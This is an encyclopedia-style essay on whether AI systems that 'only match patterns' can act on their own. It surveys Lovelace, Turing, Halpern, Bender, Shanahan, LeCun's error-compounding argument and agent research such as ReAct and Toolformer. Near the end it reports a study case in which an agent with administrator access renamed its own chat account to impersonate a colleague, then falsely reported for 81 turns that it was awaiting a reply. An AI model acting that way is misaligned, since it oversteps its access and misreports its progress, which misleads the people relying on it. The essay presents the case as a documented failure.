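# The argument that AI only matches patterns and so cannot act on its own

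## What does the argument say, and what grounds are given for it?

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) only matches patterns is an objection to describing computer systems as deciding and acting. Pattern-matching means producing outputs from statistical regularities learned from examples. People who raise the objection hold that today's systems only do this, without understanding or deciding anything, and conclude that no such system can act on its own. Programmers, linguists, philosophers and journalists have defended some version of the argument. The oldest version dates from 1843 and is about a mechanical computer that its inventor never finished. Recent versions are mostly about language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

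If the argument holds, debates about whether a person or a machine should make some decision rest on a mistake, because a machine cannot make decisions on its own. Warnings about AI systems acting against the wishes of the people running them would rest on the same mistake. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on what "acting on its own" means, and people use the phrase in at least four different senses.

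### The systems in question

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To produce a page, ordinary software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, hundreds or thousands of times.

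Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run it on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The result is good at continuing text and at little else. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column in The Argument, gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using a version that had only been pretrained. Given the prompt "who was the president in 1880", the model did not name anyone and continued the sentence by describing a president who had resigned under fire and then won a seat in Congress.

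Fine-tuning is later training that changes the same model's behaviour, for example by training it on instructions paired with good responses so that it learns to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not they resemble any example. For instance, software that a model writes might get a high score if it passes a set of tests.

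The model described so far only produces text. Some of that text can be a tool call, which surrounding software carries out as an action, such as running a program or sending a message. An AI agent combines a model with tools, some memory and a loop in which software carries out the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again until the task ends. The columnist from The Argument was also using a coding agent, Claude Code, to change the code of a video game. When the game crashed, the columnist told the agent and mentioned a screenshot on the desktop. The agent found the screenshot, read the error message in it, changed the code and reported what had gone wrong, while the columnist did something else. The game then worked.

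### The premises

Few people write the argument out in full. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system only predicts or classifies.
2. Predicting and classifying are not deciding.
3. Only something that decides can act on its own.
4. So the system cannot act on its own.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts its premises must also accept its conclusion. But the premises are different kinds of claims.

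The claim that the system only predicts or classifies is a factual one, about how engineers built and trained it and what happens inside it. Nobody disputes that a language model predicts, since it returns probabilities for the next token. The word "only" is harder to assess because it could mean two things. It could mean that the output is always a list of probabilities, which is true but reveals very little about how the model arrives at them. It could also mean that producing them involves no planning or anything else beyond prediction, which is a much stronger claim that would take experiments on the models to establish.

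Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the label "Justaism" for dismissing a model as "just" a next-token predictor or "just" a machine without further argument. They object that people who do this often fail to name the capacity the model supposedly lacks. They exempt critics who document particular deficits or who have a worked-out theory of meaning. The objection seems fair, and it matters here because nobody can test for a capacity that hasn't been named.

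The claim that predicting is not deciding is about words, or about concepts. It seems obviously right for a weather forecast, which does not cancel a picnic, but it is harder to apply to a spam filter that gives a message a 97% chance of being junk when a rule moves everything above 90% out of the inbox. The estimate is a prediction and the move is an action of some sort, but it is unclear where the decision is. Perhaps the engineer made it when setting the 90% threshold, perhaps the filter and the rule make it together, or perhaps nobody decided anything about this particular message. No measurement will settle which of these descriptions is right.

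Read in the most obvious way, the premise that predicting is not deciding also fails to establish the conclusion, because a system could do both, just as a cow both chews and digests. The critic needs a stronger premise, that nothing built from predictions could amount to a decision, however many there are and whatever the software does with them. That premise doesn't look self-evident, so it needs an argument.

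The remaining premise is that only something that makes decisions can act on its own. This is also a claim about words, and whether it is true depends on what "on its own" means.

### Four meanings of "acting on its own"

A system acts on its own in the weakest sense when it acts without sign-off, meaning that its outputs change the world with no person approving each one. In a stronger sense, it chooses the means, picking steps towards a given goal and revising them in light of results. It chooses subgoals when it adopts intermediate aims that nobody specified or expected. It has ends of its own when it pursues final goals that do not come from a user, a designer or a training process.

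| | Acting without sign-off | Choosing the means | Choosing subgoals | Having ends of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Barely: a person reads the text and does the rest | In part: it picks the steps of an answer but sees no results | Little room for it | No known case |
| Coding agent | Yes, once the user lets it run | Yes | Sometimes, though people dispute how to describe the cases | No known case |

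The critic's argument assumes that only something that makes decisions can act on its own. If acting on its own means acting without someone's approval, a thermostat refutes this premise. It turns the heating on at four in the morning while the household sleeps, yet hardly anyone thinks it decides anything. So the critic must mean something more by "acting on its own".

The argument is not helped much either if the critic means that AI systems have no goals of their own. On present evidence this is quite likely true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent can still wipe the wrong database while working towards a goal its user typed in.

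In the table's middle columns, the spam filter, the chatbot and the coding agent get different marks, although all three run on statistical regularities learned from examples. This is a problem for the argument, because it means that the fact that a system matches patterns cannot by itself settle how it scores. The definition of "choosing" requires only that a system's steps change when the results change, so the word need not beg the question of whether these systems choose, as a critic may object. The coding agent reads an error message and tries a different fix, whereas the spam filter scores the next message in the same way whatever happened to the last one, unless somebody retrains it.

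Some philosophers require more of an agent than any of these columns do. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that acting requires forming intentions, that forming intentions requires a first-person perspective, and that machines lack this perspective. *Machine Intentions* lays out her argument premise by premise.

### Machines do what someone orders them to do

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She warned readers not to expect the engine to come up with anything new: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Most later versions of the argument descend from that sentence. Mark Halpern, a programmer who joined IBM in 1957, gives the fullest modern defence of the argument in his essay *No Ghost in the Machine*, from around 2020.

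Halpern finds two claims in Lovelace's sentence: that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do, and that it can do everything they know how to order. Earlier writers argued over the "only". Halpern considers the "everything" just as important, because it explains why computers keep doing new things that look like thinking. People keep getting better at working out procedures, and the machine executes them as before. This clever explanation covers many cases, but it also means that no feat could count against the view, since each new one can be credited to progress by the programmers.

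The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already given several replies to Lovelace. In one, he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines she knew gave her no reason to believe a machine could learn, but this does not show that no machine ever could. Babbage's engine was also universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it imitate any other digital machine. So if a digital machine can learn, Babbage's engine could have imitated it.

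Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, and he answered that the same is true of surprise caused by a person or a book. He traced the objection to the false assumption that once a fact is before the mind, all its consequences are there too. If that were so, working out consequences would be worth nothing. Halpern is unimpressed by the appeal to surprise, and on this he has a point, because surprise is too unreliable to prove much either way. An audience is surprised when a magician makes an elephant vanish, and it would also be surprised if the curtain opened on the elephant still standing there.

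Turing's best reply concerns learning. He observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, and that Lovelace's dictum "appears strange" in light of this. His point fits present-day models closely. Lovelace's dictum limits a machine to what we "know how to order it to perform", but nobody knows how to write down instructions for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, or for answering a question about the presidents in verse, so developers train models instead. They write the training procedure, and the procedure finds the billions of numbers that make up the model. One can stretch "order it to perform" to cover setting up a process that will find the instructions, but then the dictum no longer rules out much.

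Halpern does discuss learning, using the example of a program that learns to recognise cats. He grants that nobody knows which features it uses; it might be relying on a stray pixel in the corner. He answers that investigators will eventually find out, and that the program will then turn out to be more software. He is no doubt right, but Lovelace's claim was about orders given beforehand, and explaining the program later doesn't show that anyone gave it such orders.

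Halpern extends the argument from thinking to acting. He considers a military robot that decides to kill, and writes that "no existing or presently conceivable robot will ever make such a decision". In his view, the program causes the robot to fire, and the responsibility lies with the programmer or with the commander who sent it. He applies the same analysis to a 1984 Senate hearing on missile defence, where officials said the president might have to cede a decision to a computer because there would be so little time. Halpern argues that both sides at the hearing were confused when they spoke of letting the computer decide. He says the choice was between a president who gives orders on the spur of the moment and one who switches on a system that already contains his orders.

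This is persuasive for a system that carries out conditions somebody wrote down in advance. It is harder to accept when, as Halpern concedes can happen, a designer puts in so many layers of processing that nobody can foresee what the system will do in a given situation. The designer has then decided to install the system, but it is unclear in what sense he has decided on the outcome. Halpern's answer is mostly about blame, which is a separate matter, since a dog's owner is responsible for a bite without having decided on it.

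Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had discussed much of this in *Science* sixty years before. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected outright the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to such things as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time, reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs were clearly better at checkers than the person who had programmed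 them.

He acknowledged that the programs were clumsy in the end game and could weigh only a fixed list of factors. But much of his worry was about speed, and it did not depend on the machine wanting anything. People may be able to understand a machine's behaviour in principle and still understand it too late, long after the machine has finished its task.

Samuel was an IBM engineer, and the checkers program was probably his own. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) appears with a photograph of him playing against it in 1959. His reply came out that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from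 these", which follow from rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

Samuel knew that program better than anyone, so his opinion deserves weight. But with the phrase about subsidiary intentions, he conceded that the machine arrives at aims nobody typed in, provided they follow by rule from aims that somebody did type in. In terms of the table, Samuel granted that a machine can choose the means, and arguably even subgoals, but denied that it has ends of its own. Wiener's warning depended only on the part Samuel granted, so the two men were largely arguing about different things.

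### The training goal is only prediction

Recent versions of the argument appeal less to orders and more to how language models are made. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper published an article in *The Atlantic* that became one of the best-known statements of the view. Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* reproduces long passages in which Harper calls language models "impressive probability gadgets" and holds that they do not and cannot understand anything. He says they produce writing by "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The case in these passages rests on that mechanism, so it would be just as strong or weak if the models never made mistakes. In *AI and the man behind the curtain*, the blogger jsr6720, a sympathetic reader, calls the description an oversimplification that quickly gets at the heart of the matter.

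A stronger version of the argument than Harper's is that if people know exactly how a machine works, and their account of it includes no step at which anything understands or decides, then understanding and deciding play no part in what the machine does. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* defends the first premise. Replying to a writer who had called language models black boxes, it insists that humanity understands them perfectly well. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a complete working language model in 200 lines of code, and none of those lines, on this view, is a step at which the model decides anything. The big commercial models are said to differ from it only in scale and efficiency.

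The lines of code are the wrong place to look for deciding, because they specify how to train and run a model but not what the trained numbers do. The same code gives gibberish with one set of numbers and a correct answer with another. Someone can therefore know the procedure without knowing what it found, like Turing's ignorant teacher. The shortness of the program is no evidence against there being any deciding among the numbers, though this doesn't show that there is any.

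The argument also infers that the finished system must be simple because its training goal is simple. Hussain and colleagues challenge this inference with a deliberately silly comparison, in which humans are "just next-child producers" because evolution selected them only for leaving descendants, even though that process produced a complicated animal. They admit that the comparison is loose, since the world in which humans evolved may have offered more to learn from than a pile of text, and they claim only that the inference fails. They add that most current models also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the statement that models train only on prediction is often out of date.

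### The output is imitation without meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has become shorthand for the whole argument. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) It comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, whose abstract raises more practical questions than the paper's later fame would suggest: how big is too big for a language model, what risks come with the technology, and what can people do about them? *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* recommends that researchers weigh the environmental and financial costs first, curate and document their data carefully instead of taking in everything on the web, check before starting whether a project fits their goals and the values of those it affects, and look for research directions other than ever larger models. This advice is for people considering whether to build bigger language models. Using the phrase to show that a coding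 agent cannot act requires an added premise about action.

The idea behind the image is that a parrot can produce a sentence without meaning anything by it, and so can a machine that has learned which words tend to go together. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, has since applied this point to chatbots. In *The AI Con*, which Slashdot quotes, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who read fluent text reflexively imagine a mind behind it, because until recently there always was one. Halpern makes the same observation about computers in general, joking that if whatever comes out of a box must originate in it, a CD player must contain an orchestra.

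This is a convincing explanation of why people give chatbots too much credit, but it is weaker evidence that the machine has no mind. It shows that people would believe in a mind whether or not there was one, so their belief is little evidence that there is one, but arguing that there is none requires other grounds.

Even if the claim about meaning is entirely correct, it makes no difference to whether a model can act without sign-off, and it is at least unclear why it should matter for choosing the means. A parrot that has learned the phrase for a voice-controlled lock will open the door by saying it, whether or not it understands the phrase. Similarly, if a model writes the command that deletes a folder, the software that carries out the tool call will delete it, whether or not the model understands the command. The absence of meaning would matter a great deal for whether to trust a chatbot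 as a friend or a therapist, which is a good part of Harper's concern.

### The failures give it away

Some people instead support the argument by pointing to AI's mistakes. Anna Mills takes this approach in LibreTexts' *AI copies patterns; it doesn't think*, written for college students. Her example is a small model that a *New York Times* journalist trained on the Harry Potter books. Before training, the model follows the words "Hermione raised her wand" with random characters. After training, it produces sentences that mention Dumbledore and the Ministry, but it also makes up a verb and describes homework as being glad about something. Mills writes that when chatbots produce nonsense, students begin to see that there is no mind behind the words.

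The model is working normally when it writes nonsense. It makes false sentences in exactly the same way as true ones, and no separate part checks them, so when a sentence does match reality that is, in her words, "partly luck". But Mills also tells the students that a model with much more training would write convincing Harry Potter sentences and would still only be matching patterns. Her conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the output being bad, and the homework example gives it little support. Like Harper's, her argument rests on the description of the mechanism.

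The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a version of the argument that does depend on the failures. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she describes how AI systems do excellently on some problems and then fail, surprisingly, on others that look much the same. A person's skill at one task is often a fair guide to their skill at similar ones, but this isn't true of these systems. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and she traces the unevenness to the limits of networks that learned by mimicking human language.

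This is a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong, which makes it more useful. If it is right, an agent will occasionally fail at a step that any competent person would manage, and researchers can measure how far it gets without help. The claim supports the conclusion that the systems are unreliable, but a system can be unreliable and still act, just as a bad driver still drives. To conclude from odd failures that a system does not act, one has to assume that acting requires a certain standard of competence, and people do not normally hold each other to that standard. Hussain and colleagues note that humans have their own fallacies and illusions, which other humans tend not to notice because they share them.

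### From language to action

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, defends the most careful version of the argument. Unlike the argument's other defenders, he makes an important distinction between the bare language model and the system that contains it.

Shanahan is as strict as Harper about the bare model. When someone asks it which country lies south of Rwanda, the question it really answers is which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Burundi" is a good answer to that question, but Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that the word "Burundi" probably comes next with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He thinks fine-tuning changes little, because the question merely becomes which words are likely to come next and would also please the people who rate the answers. He allows that training may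 have produced internal mechanisms that nobody designed. But he argues that the bare model has no beliefs in the full sense, because it has no access to anything outside the text that could show its words to be true or false, and cannot revise in the light of evidence from the world.

Shanahan treats the whole system differently from the language model alone. He thinks a plain question-answering program has no beliefs either, but the idea of its having some at least makes sense. The word "belief" becomes a little less misleading once the system can consult outside sources and correct itself by them, and less misleading again once it has cameras or a body. One of his examples is SayCan, a robot controlled in part by a language model. When a user asks it to clear up a spill, the language model scores possible next actions, such as finding a sponge, for how useful they would be. A separate module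 scores each action, based on the robot's surroundings, for whether the robot can do it at that moment. The robot then attempts the action that scores best on both, so the model's output helps connect what the robot perceives to what it does. Shanahan remains cautious, because the robot's use of language is tiny compared with a human's and its language model learned from text alone, not by living among speakers. But he says expressly that he is not arguing that a system based on a language model could never literally have beliefs or intentions.

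Shanahan's main subject is belief rather than action. But he requires a believer to have contact with something outside the text and to revise its beliefs when they conflict with it, and choosing how to reach a goal requires something similar. A coding agent that runs its program and rewrites it when it fails does both to some degree. A person could accept everything Shanahan writes about the bare model and still put the agent in a different class.

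The popular argument misses this distinction, which is easy to do because, as Shanahan points out, people use "large language model" for both the trained network and the product built around it. A statement that is true of the network (it returns probabilities for the next token) is then applied to the product, which may also run programs and send email. From there, people tend to move from "does not understand" to "does not decide" and then to "cannot do much". The quoted passages of Harper's article are about understanding, feeling and the sale of artificial companions. Yet according to The Argument, Harper has continued to promote the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. The Argument's columnist also sees the general line about word-guessing as an easy way to dismiss warnings that AI systems might act independently against human interests. An employer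 who replaces a bookkeeper with an agent needs correct accounts, whether or not the agent understands them in Harper's sense. Their accuracy depends on the model, tools and loop together, and a description of the network alone leaves out most of that system.

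## How does a system that only predicts come to take actions?

A predictor needs very little added to it before its predictions start to settle what happens. Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to look for fraud. For each card payment the classifier returns one number, p, the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank loses 500 euros when it lets a fraudulent payment through, and about 10 euros in staff time and lost goodwill when it blocks an honest one. Letting a payment through therefore costs 500p on average and blocking it costs 10(1 − p), so the bank should block when

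500p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 10/510, or about 0.02.

The filter will then block a payment with a 3% chance of fraud, even though that payment is almost certainly honest. A bank that loses 100 euros on each honest payment it blocks should use a threshold of about 0.17 and let the same payment through. The prediction alone therefore doesn't determine the action, which partly supports the critics. But the step from prediction to action takes only one line of arithmetic, and comparing average costs is the textbook way to decide under uncertainty. Once engineers connect the filter to the payment system, p determines whether a customer can pay for her groceries, without any employee reviewing the payment.

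As with the spam filter, one can say that people decided in advance, but only in the sense that the bank set the rule when it chose the two costs. The rule gives no result for this customer until the classifier supplies p.

The filter is still a poor example of a system acting on its own. It has only two possible actions and doesn't use the result of one case to decide the next. An agent built on a language model has an enormous number of possible actions, and the result of each one becomes part of its next input.

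### The agent loop

The graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, boils such an agent down to an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. ("LLM" is short for large language model.) The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which runs the tools, the memory and the loop without a person guiding each step. One turn of the loop goes like this:

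1. The harness assembles the context, meaning the user's request, a description of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model takes in the context and returns a probability for every possible next token.
3. The harness picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until the output contains a complete tool call or a final answer.
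4. If the output is a tool call, the harness carries it out.
5. The harness adds the result to the context and returns to step 2.

The neural network does its work in step 2, and all it does there is predict. But its probabilities for tokens also determine probabilities for actions. An action here is a string of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₘ, and the chance that the agent produces it, given the history h, is the product of the chances of its tokens:

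π(a | h) = P(w₁ | h) × P(w₂ | h, w₁) × … × P(wₘ | h, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

If a command consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the agent issues it with probability of about 0.68, the product of the three. If several strings would do the same thing, one adds their probabilities. Settings that make the sampling more or less random also change the numbers. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Researchers use the same notation for programs that play games or steer robots. The calculation only multiplies probabilities, so it does not depend on whether the system understands the command. Any text predictor becomes a policy in this sense once someone connects it to software that runs its text as commands.

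This also changes what "prediction" means. A forecast of rain doesn't make it rain, but in the loop the model's forecast of the next token helps produce that token, because the harness picks the token from the forecast. During pretraining, there was a right answer because somebody had already written the text. When the agent runs, nobody has written the next token. "Predicting what a competent author would have written at this point" may still be a good description of what the model does, but if the predicted text is a command to delete a file, the harness runs it and the file is deleted.

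### Five steps of a repair

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer complains that she paid for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, and the shop's developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The probabilities below are invented, and a real model would assign probabilities to many more options.

| Step | Likely actions and their probabilities | What the harness carries out | Result added to the context |
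|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the shipping file 0.70; search the code for "shipping" 0.25 | Opens the file | The code ships free only if the total is more than 50 |
| 2 | Change "more than 50" to "50 or more" 0.85; work on how the code computes the total 0.05 | Makes the change | The file is saved |
| 3 | Run the tests 0.90; tell the user the bug is fixed 0.08 | Runs the tests | One test fails: the prices added up to 49.99999999999999 |
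| 4 | Round the total to whole cents 0.80; undo the last change 0.10; tell the user the bug is fixed 0.01 | Adds the rounding | The file is saved |
| 5 | Run the tests again 0.93; tell the user the bug is fixed 0.05 | Runs the tests | All tests pass |

After the fifth step, the probability of telling the user that the bug is fixed jumps to 0.96, and the agent stops.

Between steps 2 and 4, the probability of working on the total rose from 0.05 to 0.80. The model's parameters stayed the same, and the only difference was that the context now included a failed test. If the test had passed, the agent would have reported success and not worked on the total. Because its action depended on the test result in this way, the agent did enough to count as choosing the means. A fixed script that opened the file, edited it, ran the tests and reported back would have done the same up to the third step,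 but would then have told the developer that the bug was fixed despite the failure.

The model has probably just learned what usually follows such an error message from decades of programmers rounding away stray digits like these. That explains where the choice came from, but it doesn't show, as a critic might claim, that there was no choice. An experienced programmer would also recognise 49.99999999999999 at a glance. The harness can take the most probable token every time, so the process doesn't need the random draw that a critic might say is no decision.

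The trace does not show how far ahead the model looks. The model could have produced it by considering only the next command at each step, so whether models plan is a separate question.

### How predictors became agents

Researchers were using sequence predictors to choose actions before ChatGPT existed. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT, the type of network behind OpenAI's language models, on records of video games and simulated robots instead of text. Each record listed, step by step, the situation, the action and the total reward still to come. The network learned to predict the action. To use it, the researchers entered a high figure for the reward still to come, carried out the predicted action, subtracted the reward it earned from that figure and had the network predict the next action.

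In their simplest example, the task was to find the shortest route through a network of points, and the researchers trained the model only on random walks. The model still produced shortest routes, because it had learned which steps tend to come before a quick arrival and the researchers had asked for the quickest arrival possible.

The results on four Atari games were mixed. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer, the model scored 268 at Breakout and 106 at Pong, but only 15 at Qbert, where a conventional reinforcement-learning method reached 104. Every method did very badly at Seaquest. In the simulated robot tasks, where data was plentiful, Chen and colleagues found that imitating only the best-scoring part of the records often worked about as well as their method. This suggests that much of the method's success comes from picking out good examples to copy. A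 critic may fairly call that pattern-matching, but it still produced a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions.

The next step was to do this with a model that had learned from text and had no training in the task. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, without changing any of them. The prompt contained one to six worked examples. The model then produced a mixture of "thoughts", which are notes that have no effect outside the text, and actions, to which the environment responded with an observation. For factual questions, it had three actions: search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase within the entry, and finish with an answer.

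With one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in a text-based game about household chores and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. On a set of difficult factual questions, it did slightly worse than the same model reasoning without Wikipedia (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the wrong answers and attributed 56% of the failures without Wikipedia to invented facts, but none of the failures with Wikipedia. ReAct often failed instead by repeating the same thought and action.

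*ReAct* credits its success to the interplay of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. It attributes the results in the household game to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, and reports that changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms can disrupt the method. If that is right, ReAct is an even better counterexample to the premise, because fairly shallow pattern-matching was enough to complete the chores.

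Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a fairly small language model to call tools by training it only to predict the next token. They had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran all the calls, and kept a call only if its result made the words after it easier to predict. For example, a sentence might say that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The "29%" is much easier to predict if a calculator has just returned 0.29. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful calls left in. On a test that asks for missing facts, the model called a question-answering tool 98% of the time and beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size.

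In Toolformer, a special token opens a tool call. To see how the model would do without tools, Schick and colleagues set that token's probability to zero. Whether the model used a calculator therefore depended on the probability it gave the token, much as the decision on the card payment depended on p. People chose the threshold here too. The software opened a call whenever the token was among the ten most likely, and it allowed at most one call per text.

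*GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) connected Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, using a prompt with examples of how to query them. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its queries, is about fifteen lines long. It runs the model one token at a time. When the model outputs an arrow, the harness fetches the page at the last web address in the text and pastes in the reply. When the model outputs a blank line, the harness stops and reads off the answer. For one question about a genetic variant, the system looked up the variant, found the gene LRRC23 in the reply and then used a second query to look up what that gene does.

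GeneGPT, which uses Codex with added tools, averaged 0.83 on nine genomics tasks. Five language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.16, and Microsoft's New Bing, which could search the web, scored 0.44. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites these results against the idea that the models are just next-token predictors, writing, "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not." But Lin counts Bing among the models without tools, and none of the other models was Codex, so the predictor had changed as well.

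The scores on individual tasks are better evidence. GeneGPT, using a search tool built for the purpose, scored 0.66 at matching a stretch of DNA to a species or a place in the human genome, and no other system scored above 0.10. On questions about what genes do, which many web pages cover, Bing scored 0.91 and GeneGPT 0.84.

### Do small errors multiply?

An agent that works through a long chain of predictions has many chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made this into the best-known mathematical argument against language models. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) lets e be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, the chance of producing 100 tokens without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about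 0.37, and the chance for 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004. In his slides, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also lists using tools among the things these models are not good for, although Meta, where he worked, had released Toolformer a year earlier. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still making the argument in September 2025.

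This argument is better than most similar ones because it leads to a prediction. It allows that a predictor might act, but implies that it can't do so for long before something goes wrong.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions what goes into it. The formula assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, that errors are independent of each other, and that nothing ever undoes them. Miranda proposes testing it against a model with recovery, though without having run the test. Suppose an agent that is on track goes off track with probability e at each step, and an agent that is off track gets back with probability r. The chance that it is on track after n steps is then

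r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.3, the chance levels off at about 0.97 as the task gets longer.

Real agents are probably somewhere in between, because some errors, such as sending the wrong email, can't be undone. If one error in ten is permanent and the agent soon repairs the rest, its chance of avoiding permanent errors still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but at a tenth of the rate. With e at 1%, it has about a 37% chance of getting through a 1,000-step task without a permanent error. Recovery then raises the limit on task length about tenfold but doesn't remove it.

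LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, and that assumption could fail in either direction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the formula is tight when errors are independent and loose otherwise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how results could be worse than the formula implies, because a model that has made an error predicts everything afterwards from a corrupted text, which can lead to more errors.

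In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter points out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. Another replies that a long output drifts away from anything in the training data, where the model has few examples of how to recover. In a chess game from the same thread, GPT-4 played decent legal moves until about 30 moves in. It then got the positions of its king and rooks wrong and suggested three moves, all illegal.

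The discussion also offers a response to the worry about drift that seems right, at least for some skills. The internet is full of small grammatical mistakes followed by correct text, so a model can learn to recover from mistakes as one more pattern to match. An agent also gets results from outside its own text, which GPT-4 lacked in that game. A chess program that rejected illegal moves would have caught all three that GPT-4 made.

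In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from their own errors. They collected 1,259 records of agents using computers and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors without help in desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, and 32.8% in web tasks. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. All the models tested were well behind the best ones of late 2026, so current agents may do better.

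These rates are well above the zero that LeCun's formula assumes, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, repairs 54.8% of its errors and fails the task if it leaves any error unrepaired. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 64%, but its chance of completing 1,000 is still only about 1%. Duan and colleagues also found that repairing only some errors didn't seem to help much. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Some of that gap may be because errors in easier tasks are easier to repair.

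Feedback helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it changed its own account name to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

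Wang and colleagues then had Claude, Anthropic's model, review 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents recover in general, because the study left out successful runs, but they show that a result can be in the context without changing what the agent does next. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

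Better harnesses can make up for some of this. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save matching copies of the agent's context and its working environment, so that the agent can go back to an earlier point and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates in the paper's experiments. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

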